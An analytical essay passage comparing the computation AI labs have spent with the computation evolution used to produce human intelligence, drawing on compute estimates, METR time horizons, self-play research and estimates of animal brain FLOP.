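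Selection can also favour genomes that are good at evolving. In fruit flies, switching on a single gene in the wrong place makes an eye grow on a leg. A mutation can therefore move or duplicate a whole organ, so it is much more likely to be useful than a random change to a million parameters. So the estimate of 330,000 may exaggerate natural selection's disadvantage.

Evolution and AI engineers may also differ in the range of designs they search. Lin, whose review Ahuja and Schmidt summarise, thinks that evolution searched a much larger space of designs than the algorithms of 2020 cover. Brains have a complicated mixture of forward and backward connections, and their structure changes during life, while the structure of most artificial networks stays fixed. If the space can be defined, Lin suggests estimating its size and then calculating how much computation various methods would need to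 search it. A smaller space would take engineers less computation to search, provided that it contains a good enough design.

### Do changes to AI designs behave like mutations?

Spiro (2026) tries to measure the advantage of foresight directly in *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures*, which compiles 935 ablation experiments from 161 publications. In an ablation experiment, researchers remove or alter one component of an AI system and measure how its performance changes. Biologists do something similar when they disable a gene.

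The main analysis covers 568 experiments that removed a component. Performance fell in 68% of them, stayed about the same in 19% and improved in 13%. In the organisms Spiro used for comparison, between 1% and 6% of mutations are beneficial. Both the experiments and the mutations had many small effects and a few very harmful ones, and the distribution of effects in the experiments was closest in shape to those for fruit flies and yeast. Spiro concludes that this shape depends on the set of possible designs, not on the search method, and that the higher share of improvements measures the advantage of directed search.

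The second conclusion does not follow. Researchers usually run an ablation to show that a component they have already chosen is worth having, so the 13% is the share of chosen components that turned out to be harmful, not the share of new ideas that work. All the cases in which removing a component improved results also come from the 795 experiments that a language model extracted from publications. None of the 140 that Spiro collected by hand showed an improvement. Spiro thinks the hand-collected set was too narrow, but a program that sometimes treated a lower error rate as a worse score would produce the same difference.

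The similarity in shape is also inexact. Spiro did not have individual measurements for most organisms and rebuilt their curves from published summaries. Spiro describes one measure of shape, 0.65 for AI, as within a biological range of 0.2 to 0.6, but it is slightly above that range. Spiro also accepts that any complex system made of parts might show the same pattern. Removing random components from an airliner would usually do harm and would occasionally be disastrous, and tests that make small changes to ordinary software give a similar result.

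But even a perfect match would not show how much computation the search needs. In the example with a million parameters, the gradient and the random nudges are applied to the same network, so random changes to it have the same distribution of effects. Yet the random nudges need 330,000 times as much computation as the gradient. The study does support the modest conclusion that a well-tuned AI system, like an organism, is easier to damage than to improve, and that engineers who change it without a good theory should expect most of their changes to fail.

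### How close the brain is to optimal

If the brain is a poor design, engineers can match it without finding the best possible mind. Yudkowsky argues in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that brains are very far from optimal, citing their speed, precision and energy use.

The argument from speed uses the 100-step rule, a rule of thumb from neuroscience. Neurons are so slow that a brain can take at most about 100 steps in sequence in the time it needs to recognise an object. A chip can take far more steps in sequence, which is a real advantage, but modern AI makes limited use of it. GPT-3 is rather like a brain in this respect, because it passes each word through 96 layers and does most of the work in parallel. Newer models use the advantage more when they write out thousands of words of reasoning before answering.

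Yudkowsky argues that exact parts can easily imitate noisy ones, but that the reverse is hard. Neurons, for example, would need many synapses to add two 16-bit numbers reliably. Precision matters a great deal for arithmetic but less for neural networks, which tolerate so much imprecision that engineers have moved from 32-bit numbers to 16, 8 and sometimes 4 bits to save computation. The brain's noisy synapses may therefore be a sensible way to save resources.

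Finally, Yudkowsky estimates that the brain uses about half a million times the thermodynamic minimum energy for its computation. Neurons must pump thousands of ions across their membranes after every signal. By contrast, ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes the molecule cells use as fuel, is close to 100% efficient. It is more than 1.5 billion years old, and all of metabolism depends on it. Yudkowsky infers that natural selection perfects old and simple things but leaves recent and complicated ones, including the software for general intelligence, far from their limits.

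Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, replied that the brain is near the limits for something that has to run on little energy, stay at body temperature and send signals over centimetres. Cannell argues that moving a signal along a wire uses energy for every nanometre, and that a synapse does in one physical event what would take a digital circuit many switching operations. On his account, neurons evolved to be slow because that saves energy, and comparing the brain's energy use with the theoretical minimum for erasing a bit is misleading. A later critic answered that the energy used by wiring isn't fundamental and that better wires could carry signals with far smaller losses.

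Most of this dispute about hardware makes no difference to a forecast in FLOP, because the number of operations a mind needs depends on its algorithm. A mind can have an excellent algorithm and wasteful hardware, or the reverse. Cannell's reply matters mainly because, if neurons are close to their practical limits, Yudkowsky can't cite them as proof that natural selection leaves brains badly optimised.

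But good neurons would not show that the brain's algorithms are good. Natural selection has been improving neurons for more than half a billion years, in every animal that has them, but has had only a few million years to improve whatever is special about human thought. The basic methods of learning are much older than these recent additions and may be well optimised, so the additions are the most likely to have room for improvement. If so, there are probably many designs at least as capable as the human brain, and finding any one of them should be easier than finding the best.

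## Estimating what AI labs have spent and what it has bought

Gradient descent is a better search method than natural selection for at least part of the work of producing intelligence. To estimate how much computation this has saved AI labs, we need to know how much they have used and how intelligent the resulting systems are.

### Estimating one training run

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token in training, the forward and backward passes together take about 6 FLOP per parameter, so:

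Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

OpenAI trained GPT-3's 175 billion parameters on about 300 billion tokens:

6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11) = 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP

If a lab keeps these numbers secret, an estimator can work from its hardware instead:

Training compute ≈ chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that chips achieve in practice. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15% to 35% for ordinary training. If a V100 runs at 5 × 10^13 FLOP/s, as Christiano assumed, 10,000 of them would take about a week to train GPT-3.

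The formula based on parameters can overstate the computation used to train many newer models, which use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, unless it counts only those parameters. It also leaves out much of the computation in reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. Writing the attempt takes another 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, so a model that trains on everything it writes needs about 8 instead of 6. Chips also run at lower utilisation while a model is writing.

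### The largest runs

| Year | Model | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 3 × 10^23 |
| 2022 | PaLM | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | 2 × 10^25 |
| 2025 | Grok 3 | More than 10^26 |
| 2025 | Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 |

Grok 4, from xAI (now SpaceXAI), had the largest training run for which Epoch AI gives an estimate. The run took about 1,600 times as much computation as GPT-3's, which is growth of about 4.4-fold a year between the two models.

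Labs have probably trained larger models since Grok 4. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown five-fold a year, or about 10,000-fold since 2020. A 10,000-fold increase from GPT-3 would give 3 × 10^27 FLOP by late 2026, six times Grok 4's total.

The hardware for such a run exists. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, the largest known AI data centre, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s, an Nvidia chip with a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers. At 35% utilisation, Colossus 2 could repeat Grok 4's training in 11 days. Data centre capacity also limits how large a secret run could be, because even a year-long run on all of Colossus 2 would use only 1.6 × 10^28 FLOP.

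The size of the final training run is a poor guide to a model's ability. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that xAI gave Grok 4 more initial training data than any earlier model had received, but evaluators did not find it much better than smaller models such as GPT-5. OpenAI also used less computation for GPT-5's final run than for GPT-4.5's, according to Epoch AI, although it probably used more in total to develop GPT-5 once experiments are included.

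### Counting experiments and failures

To match what evolution's total covers, the labs' total has to include experiments and abandoned models. Denain and Wu compared what three companies spent on computation for research and development with the cost of the final training runs for the models they released:

| Company | Research and development compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
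| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |

The rest went on experiments, generating artificial training data, and models that the companies never released. For OpenAI, counting only final runs would miss about nine-tenths of the spending. It would miss a somewhat smaller share of the computation, because chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run.

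OpenAI's projected 2025 budget for research and development compute was about $9 billion. At $2 an hour for a chip like the H100, that pays for 4.5 billion chip-hours. At 25% utilisation, those hours yield about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, eight times Grok 4's total.

We can check this against the number of chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing capacity of five leading developers at the end of 2025, measured in H100-equivalents:

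| Developer | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 |

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* defines one H100-equivalent as a peak speed of 1.979 × 10^15 operations per second on 8-bit numbers. In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its computation for research and training and the rest to serve users. If half of its chips ran at a quarter of their peak speed for a year, they would perform 1.4 × 10^28 FLOP. This is about three times the figure based on spending, mainly because OpenAI had far fewer chips for most of 2025 and because the peak speed for 8-bit numbers is twice that for 16-bit numbers. A round figure of 10^28 FLOP is accurate enough here.

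The field also learned from other labs' failures, so a wider count includes all five developers. Their 6.1 million H100-equivalents have a combined peak of 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP/s, roughly the computing speed of ten million human brains by Cotra's figures. At a quarter of that speed, they would perform about 10^29 FLOP in a year. This is a generous estimate of the computation used for search, because it includes the computation used to serve customers.

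The widest count covers every AI chip in the world. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, which implies a worldwide total of 12 to 17 million H100-equivalents. Running all of them at peak speed for a year would bring the count to about 10^30 FLOP.

Including other years does not change the totals much. OpenAI's computing capacity roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, and at that rate all the earlier years together would add about a third to the 2025 figure. Including 2026 would add more, but would still raise the totals by less than one order of magnitude. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computation that year, roughly triple its 2025 budget, and Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

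The researchers' thinking is also part of the search. If 100,000 people have worked on AI, and we count everything their brains did in their first 32 years, at 10^24 FLOP each, that adds 10^29 FLOP, which still leaves the total near 10^30.

### What the computation has bought

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. It pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records their times. It then gives a model the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time a person needs. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that the time horizon describes a task's difficulty, not how long the model works on it. Models are usually several times faster than people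 on the tasks they complete.

METR put the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 at about two and a quarter hours in August 2025. When METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. METR's original results showed the horizon doubling every four months, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). A November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially but were getting harder to measure.

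A model with a time horizon of eight hours can't necessarily do eight hours of an experienced employee's work. The tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and the people METR timed knew no more about them than a new hire would. A 50% chance of success can also be an average of very different success rates on different tasks. Among tasks about as long as its time horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

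Multiplying the time horizon by a given factor is also harder at some lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take a person 30 minutes are barely harder for an AI than tasks that take two. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours. This makes the time horizon a poor measure of how much intelligence each extra FLOP has added, though it remains good evidence that models can now do substantial professional work.

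Mathematics provides evidence about AI ability at the top of the human range. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns a function that helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, describes the proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several proof-checking programs.

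In the six months before the proof, OpenAI's systems had also resolved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, solved the Navier–Stokes problem and produced 706 other significant results that the company released together. The speed surprised experts. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050.

Tao had also said that mathematicians value such problems partly because solving them should require a new kind of mathematics or an unexpected connection between fields. If the proof contains either, it is evidence of creativity as well as endurance, but mathematicians have not yet been able to judge this because the proof is long and rough. Because an expert, Alpöge, contributed to the proof, it is also weaker evidence of the model's ability than a proof the model produced alone would be.

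### Where ability is uneven

The same generation of models does badly at some work that seems much easier. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Results on ordinary work are mixed too. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard expected of an employee. The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI systems can complete freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis well enough for a paying client. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Anthropic's Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8% of projects, up from 2.5% for the best system when the index began. Fable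 5 is no longer Anthropic's latest model, so the current figure may be higher. Models are also still weaker at visual and physical tasks than at text.

A ratio between two amounts of computation is meaningful only if both produced the same thing. Suppose the standard is completing a well-specified software task that takes a professional two hours. GPT-5 met it about half the time, and evolution met it by producing people who can learn to program. But evolution's total also includes the computation that produced sight, movement and social life, so the comparison makes the labs look more efficient than they are. If the standard is doing any desk job as well as a competent employee, evolution has met it and labs have not, so we can record how much computation labs have used so far but cannot calculate a ratio.

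### The lifetime anchor

The lifetime anchor starts from the 10^24 FLOP that a person's brain performs by age 32. Cotra raised this about a thousandfold, to 10^27 FLOP, to allow for engineers being worse designers than nature. The final median is higher, at 10^28 FLOP. Epoch AI explains that a lower figure would have implied a substantial chance that the computation used for AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, was already enough for transformative AI.

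Here are the labs' totals beside both anchors. The gaps are in orders of magnitude:

| What the count includes | Total (FLOP) | Compared with the lifetime anchor (10^28) | Compared with the evolution anchor (10^41) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The largest known training run | 5 × 10^26 | 1.3 below | 14.3 below |
| One year of OpenAI's research and training | 10^28 | Equal | 13 below |
| One year of all five developers' computation | 10^29 | 1 above | 12 below |
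| One year of every AI chip in the world at peak speed | 10^30 | 2 above | 11 below |

Only the single training run is a fair comparison for the lifetime anchor, because a person's childhood does not include evolution's failures on the way to the human brain. The wider counts are fairer for the evolution anchor, which includes those failures.

Training Grok 4 took 500 times as much computation as the unadjusted lifetime figure of 10^24 FLOP. If today's models have at most matched human intelligence, training them is much less efficient than a person's learning, at least when we ignore what the brain has at birth. The adjusted figures of 10^27 and 10^28 FLOP look far more accurate, since models reached expert level at many tasks with training runs not far below them. Cotra gave the lifetime anchor only half as much weight as the evolution anchor.

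Some of that agreement is built in, because Cotra raised the median partly on the grounds that smaller amounts had not been enough. Cotra's figures also assume the methods of 2020. Algorithms have improved since then, so a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025 was equivalent to a considerably larger run with 2020 methods. Success near 10^27 FLOP is therefore only modest evidence that the brain is a good guide to how much computation training takes.

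### What the gap with evolution shows

On one reading, present systems already match human intelligence for most purposes. If so, labs needed at least 11 orders of magnitude less computation than evolution used, and the premise that they are about as efficient as evolution is badly wrong. The best argument for this reading is breadth, since a single model can write software, converse in dozens of languages and contribute to a proof that mathematicians had sought since 1859. Many of the failures also look temporary, since the best result on the Remote Labor Index has risen more than six-fold. Astral Codex Ten pointed out in 2026 that labs have also come this far without a fundamentally new approach.

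Big errors in the estimates also wouldn't close the gap. If we count evolution's computation only for a line of ten million animals with brains as fast as ours, its total falls to 10^38 FLOP, still eight orders of magnitude above the broadest count of the labs' computation.

On the other reading, models lack something essential to human intelligence, so the labs' search is unfinished and their total so far is only a minimum for what it will take. The missing ability is most likely judgement about problems with no answer to check. Reinforcement learning has driven much of the recent progress in mathematics and coding, where a program can score each attempt. It is much harder to use when success is vague or takes months to confirm, as when a scientist chooses a research direction. METR (2026) reviewed Claude Mythos 5.2, a version of Anthropic's strongest public model, and found a substantial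 improvement on checkable tasks, but still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. Williams also raises the possibility that the ability to solve the hardest mathematical problems does not extend far beyond abstract fields.

Evolution's history shows why an unfinished search is hard to judge. At Cotra's constant rate, the last ten million years account for only 3% of the 10^41 FLOP. Someone who inspected the results after 97% of the computation would have found apes, but no writing or mathematics. If AI is at a similar stage, the remaining progress may take little computation, but it could take a lot if the missing abilities are ones that evolution developed early. Today's models don't correspond to any stage of evolution, since they can do advanced mathematics but lack some basic animal skills.

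The evidence for missing abilities is strong enough that we shouldn't treat the search as complete. But that does little to support the claim that labs and evolution are equally efficient. If supplying what is missing takes 1,000 times as much computation as the widest count so far, the total would be 10^33 FLOP, still eight orders of magnitude below evolution's. Even Cotra's median for skills with very slow feedback, 10^37 FLOP, is four orders of magnitude below it. For labs to need as much as evolution used, the remaining work would have to take about 100 billion times as much computation as all the world's AI chips together could perform in a year at the end of 2025.

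## Deciding how much of evolution's work the labs inherited

AI labs appear to have used at least 11 orders of magnitude less computation than evolution, but they inherited some of evolution's work. Language models learn from text that people wrote with evolved brains. Neuroscience inspired some network designs, and evolution also produced the researchers who chose among those designs. A fair comparison might therefore add part of evolution's 10^41 FLOP to the labs' total.

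### What human culture adds

The text is the easiest part to price. Suppose a model learns from 10^13 words, and people took 1.5 seconds to write each one, a typing speed of 40 words a minute. At 10^15 FLOP/s, their brains performed:

10^13 words × 1.5 s × 10^15 FLOP/s = 1.5 × 10^28 FLOP

That is close to what OpenAI used for research and training in 2025. The figure leaves out the thinking before the writing, which can be most of the work. A mathematician may spend three years on a proof that takes a day to write down. But even a thousand hours of thought for every hour of writing would raise the total only to about 10^31 FLOP.

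A far more generous estimate counts everything human brains have ever done, including sleep and all the work that left no written trace. If 10^11 people have lived for 10^9 seconds each, or about 32 years, the total is:

10^11 people × 10^9 s × 10^15 FLOP/s = 10^35 FLOP

The number of people and the writing speed are both assumptions, but neither has to be exact, because all of human culture comes to 10^35 FLOP, a millionth of the 10^41 FLOP estimated for evolution. On Cotra's figures, the world's worms perform 10^35 FLOP every 300 years. Even on the lower estimate of 10^38 FLOP for evolution, culture is only a thousandth of the total.

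People inherit culture too, so it belongs on both sides of the comparison. In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 podcast interview, Patel cites the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's example of seal hunting in the Arctic. Nobody could work out alone how to find a seal, kill it and prepare the meat safely, so hunters learn by imitating their elders. Programmers depend on earlier generations in the same way. Cotra's total for evolution runs up to the present and already includes all those human lives, so counting them in the labs' total as well treats both sides alike.

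### Charging for the design of the brain

The expensive item is the evolved design of the brain, as the totals show:

| What we charge the labs for | Labs' total (FLOP) | Orders of magnitude below evolution |
|---|---|---|
| A year of every AI chip in the world | 10^30 | 11 |
| The chips and the writing of the training text | 10^30 | 11 |
| The chips and every human life so far | 10^35 | 6 |
| The chips and the whole evolution of the brain | 10^41 | 0 |

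If the labs' total includes all the computation evolution used to produce the human brain, the comparison is useless. The labs would look about as efficient as evolution even if they had built their models in an afternoon on one graphics card. The same would be true of any inventor, including the inventor of the pocket calculator, because they all relied on an evolved brain.

Counting part of evolution's computation toward the labs' total makes more sense, but nobody knows how much to count, because a little copied information can save a lot of searching. A six-digit lock has a million combinations, but someone who already knows three of the digits has only a thousand left to try, a reduction of 99.9%. Evolution improved brains gradually, so its search was less blind than guessing a combination. Still, a few crucial ideas taken from the brain could have saved researchers much of the work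 of finding them.

Jacob Cannell thinks researchers did take such ideas. In a discussion of Yudkowsky's essay on biological forecasts, he argued that deep learning is partly reverse engineering of the brain, openly so at DeepMind. A search that copies another's result ends in the same place, even if it takes a different route. Cannell also thinks there is relatively little to copy. *A Decade Later* (2025) summarises his 2015 proposal that the brain is a general-purpose learning system rather than a patchwork of genetically programmed modules. Another participant replied that DeepMind's researchers rely on insight, which evolution lacks, so we can learn little about their route from evolution's.

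The history of language models suggests that labs copied only modestly from the brain directly. Early image-recognition networks borrowed from the brain's visual system, but the transformer, the design behind most language models, came from engineering work on machine translation. Gradient descent comes from calculus. Some of the similarities between networks and brains may exist because both had to solve the same problems.

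In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Steven Byrnes argues that engineers have taken over evolution's job. Byrnes compares the genome to the code that programmers write, a person's lifetime of learning to a training run, and an adult's way of thinking to the trained model. People who wanted a machine with flapping wings studied birds and aerodynamics, built something and improved it, rather than breeding generations of candidates. Byrnes expects the same for intelligence, because automated search works best for programs that take little computation to run and are too complicated to write by hand, such as one that recognises trucks. Learning algorithms take a lot of computation to test and rest on a few simple principles, so they suit human designers.

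On this account, the computation in the labs' search consists of their experiments and their researchers' thinking, both of which the 10^30 FLOP already includes. Byrnes may have underrated automated search, though. He acknowledged that training had given GPT-3 a limited ability to learn as it reads, but doubted that this kind of learning would be enough for general intelligence. Later models are much better at learning this way.

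Inheritance could in principle save far more. In *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, Byrnes supposes that human intelligence comes from a learning algorithm that researchers will eventually understand. Training would then take about as much computation as a human childhood, 10^24 FLOP, or less. A chip could run the brain's algorithm without simulating its neurons, just as a laptop can multiply two numbers far faster directly than by simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator. Byrnes does not fully believe these assumptions. If they are right, a lab could succeed with 17 orders of magnitude less computation than evolution used, but largely because researchers could study a working brain that had already evolved.

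### Imitation against experience

Researchers also disagree about how much human text contributes. In *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025), the early OpenAI researcher Andrej Karpathy calls pre-training "our crappy evolution". Pre-training is the stage in which a model learns to predict text. He points out that a zebra can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes of birth. It would not get far if it began by twitching its muscles at random, as an untrained network would. A network with billions of random parameters also needs a starting point, and since labs cannot rerun evolution, they provide one by training it on text from the internet.

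Karpathy's own experience supports this. In an interview with Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025), he describes an early OpenAI project to train agents to operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse. An agent that presses keys at random almost never earns a reward, so it has nothing to learn from. Labs now train such agents successfully by starting with a language model. Chips and algorithms have also improved, so training on text may not explain all of the progress.

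Patel objected that evolution gives an animal a way to learn, whereas pre-training gives a model knowledge. Karpathy partly agreed, but said that during pre-training a model both picks up facts and develops general procedures, such as working out a new task from a few examples in its instructions. Karpathy would like to remove much of the knowledge and keep the procedures, because models rely on their memory too much.

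How much inherited computation we should count against the labs depends on what their models learn from text. Facts come from culture, so they took at most 10^35 FLOP to produce. But a model that imitates people's reasoning may also acquire methods of thought that depend on the brain's evolved design. In that case, the model inherits some of what evolution used 10^41 FLOP to find, and we do not know how much.

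Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for work on reinforcement learning, thinks imitation is the wrong place to start. He told Patel that language models learn what a person would say, not what will happen in the world, and that they have no goal to tell good actions from bad ones. Animals learn by trying things and seeing the consequences, and he considers language and culture a thin layer on top of that ability. He expects a much larger saving from copying what one machine has learned into the next, so that new machines don't have to start again as every child does.

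Sutton has since co-founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continually from their own experience. According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton estimates that language models account for roughly a quarter of intelligence. If he is right, human text helps the labs only a little and may even hold them back.

Animals are weak evidence for that view, because a squirrel that learns from experience does so with a brain that evolution designed. Progress in mathematics also poses a problem for it. When Patel mentioned that models had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, Sutton replied that mathematics is closer to planning than to learning how the physical world works. Models first trained on human text have since proved famous theorems and completed long programming tasks. Karpathy therefore has the better account of what has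 worked so far, but Sutton's prediction that learning from experience will eventually work better remains open.

### Systems trained without human examples

Researchers can find out what human examples contribute by training a system without them. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat a world champion at Go in 2016, began by learning from human games. Its 2017 successor, AlphaZero, began with random parameters and played only against itself. It searched ahead through possible moves, used a neural network to judge the positions, and trained the network on the results, which improved the next search. *Learning to Play* (2026) explains that self-play also moves training from easy to hard, because the opponent improves at the same rate as the learner. AlphaZero became stronger than AlphaGo, so human games were unnecessary and may have been a handicap.

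Self-play now takes much less computation than it did then. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent for a strategy game in which players cannot see the whole map. The agent used no human games and learned only from whether it won or lost. After seven days of training on four graphics chips, it beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and by 32 to 18. If each chip ran no faster than an H100 at peak speed, training took at most 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP, which is what a human brain performs in a month.

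These systems learned nothing from human play, but people still supplied the learning algorithm, the network design and a perfect simulator of the game. Reinforcement learning grew partly out of psychologists' theories of how animals learn. Karpathy doubts that the results extend to the real world, since Go has exact rules and a clear winner. He considers it a harder version of tic-tac-toe.

Several projects have applied self-play to language models. In Absolute Zero (2025) and R-Zero, a model sets itself problems and learns from its attempts to solve them. *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) notes that most such work covers code and mathematics, where a program can check the answers, and *OpenSIR* (2025) similarly notes that Absolute Zero depends on outside checks. Researchers describe these methods as using "zero data", but that describes only the extra training. The models had already learned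 from a vast amount of human text, so these methods hardly escape the inheritance objection.

*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026) comes much closer. Its training starts with random parameters and uses no human text. One network, the generator, writes short programs that produce sequences of data when run. A second network, the learner, trains to predict what comes next in each sequence. The generator earns a reward for programs at the edge of the learner's ability. To detect these, the researchers check whether the corrections the learner's parameters need point in the same direction as their recent changes.

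As the researchers used more computation, the learner became steadily better at predicting natural data it had never trained on. It also learned new tasks from examples without any change to its parameters. So at least some of the general procedures that Karpathy attributes to internet text can arise without that text. But better prediction falls far short of the ability to write software or hold a conversation, and a model that has never seen human text cannot have learned what the words in it refer to. People also designed both networks and the training method.

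A stronger test may come from Ineffable Intelligence, a company founded by David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*, reports that the company, valued at $5 billion, wants to build superintelligence with the methods of those game-playing systems. Success would show that labs can do without human examples well beyond games. But it would still depend partly on the researchers' evolved brains, as any experiment designed by people does.

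### When to charge for the inheritance

Whether to count the work labs inherited from evolution towards their total depends on the purpose of the comparison. A forecaster estimating the cost of transformative AI should leave it out, because a lab has to buy chips and electricity but doesn't have to pay for half a billion years of animal evolution. Labs can also get published research and existing text for a tiny fraction of what they originally took to produce. This is a strong reason to expect labs to need much less than 10^41 FLOP, even if their algorithms are no better than evolution's.

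The human text that labs get for free is finite, and it records some skills badly, such as how to handle an unfamiliar tool or run a business for ten years. If models need experience that nobody has written down, labs will have to generate it with simulators, robots or long trials, and the forecaster should include that cost.

Judging whether the labs' algorithms are as good as nature's does require counting what the labs inherited. The gap of 11 orders of magnitude reflects both the quality of the algorithms and the head start. Counting the computation behind all of human culture as part of the labs' total reduces the gap to six orders of magnitude, and an unknown part of the remainder reflects what researchers and models took from the evolved brain. The labs' low use of computation is therefore good evidence that they don't need as much as evolution used, but it doesn't show that their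 algorithms would have beaten natural selection from the same starting point.

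## Testing AI against animals at equal computation

Another way to judge AI labs' designs is to compare a model with an animal whose brain performs about as many FLOP per second. This compares finished designs rather than the searches that produced them, so it is mainly evidence about how much computation a human-level model would need to run.

The comparison is only informative if natural selection favoured animals that did the task well and engineers trained the model to do it. A person uses about a quadrillion times as much computation as a calculator to add two numbers, but there was never much natural selection for being good at arithmetic. The rival hypotheses must also predict different results. If labs' designs are about as good as nature's, a model that runs at a bee's 10^10 FLOP/s should be able to do what a bee does. If they are far worse, the model should need thousands of times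 more computation to match the bee, and if they are better, it should need much less. A small difference can't show which hypothesis is right, because nobody knows how much computation an animal uses to within a factor of ten.

### How much computation animal brains perform

The usual estimate adds the cost of passing signals across synapses to the cost of working out when each neuron should fire:

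FLOP/s = synapses × signals per second × FLOP per signal + neurons × FLOP/s per neuron

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, estimated these values for people. Eleni Shor, an intern at Open Philanthropy, applied them to bees in 2021, assuming that bee neurons work much like ours. Each synapse passes between 0.1 and 1 signals a second, each signal takes between 1 and 100 FLOP, and each neuron needs between 10^2 and 10^6 FLOP/s. With central values of 0.3, 10 and 10^4, a bee's million neurons and billion synapses perform 1.3 × 10^10 FLOP/s. The same method gives figures for other animals, and the human row shows Carlsmith's own:

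| Animal | Neurons | Synapses | Central estimate (FLOP/s) | Range (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nematode | 302 | 7,000 | 3 × 10^6 | 3 × 10^4 to 3 × 10^8 |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | 5 × 10^7 | 2 × 10^9 | 2 × 10^7 to 10^11 |
| Honeybee | 10^6 | 10^9 | 10^10 | 2 × 10^8 to 10^12 |
| Mouse | 7 × 10^7 | 3 × 10^11 | 2 × 10^12 | 4 × 10^10 to 10^14 |
| Human | 9 × 10^10 | 10^14 to 10^15 | 10^15 | 10^13 to 10^17 |

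The fly's counts come from *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (2025). The mouse's synapse count is an extrapolation from one cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, where researchers found about 4,400 synapses per neuron.

The central estimate for a nematode is 300 times Cotra's 10^4 FLOP/s, and using it would raise the estimate of evolution's total computation to 3 × 10^43 FLOP. But the method is poorly suited to worms, because few of their neurons are thought to fire in an all-or-nothing way, as ours do.

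The ranges would be much wider if they included more detailed neuron models. *The case for emulating insect brains using anatomical "wiring diagrams"* (2018) gives 10^10 FLOP/s for a honeybee with simple neurons and about 10^16 with detailed ones, which is more than the usual estimate for a person. Anyone comparing animals must therefore use the same level of detail for all of them. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) puts the mouse at about 10^14 FLOP/s, the top of its range, because it allows between 0.3 and 4 million FLOP/s for each neuron. A single Nvidia Blackwell Ultra chip can compute that fast, but it has only 288 gigabytes of memory, and the simulation would need one or two thousand.

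GPT-3 uses two FLOP per parameter for each token, so at 50 tokens a second it runs at about 2 × 10^13 FLOP/s. That is ten times the central estimate for a mouse and a fiftieth of the one for a human. A model that used 10^12 parameters for every token would run at 10^14 FLOP/s, a tenth of the human figure. Such models write software and prove theorems but can't do many things that a mouse can, so researchers have looked for tasks that both an animal and a model can attempt.

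### Bees and image models

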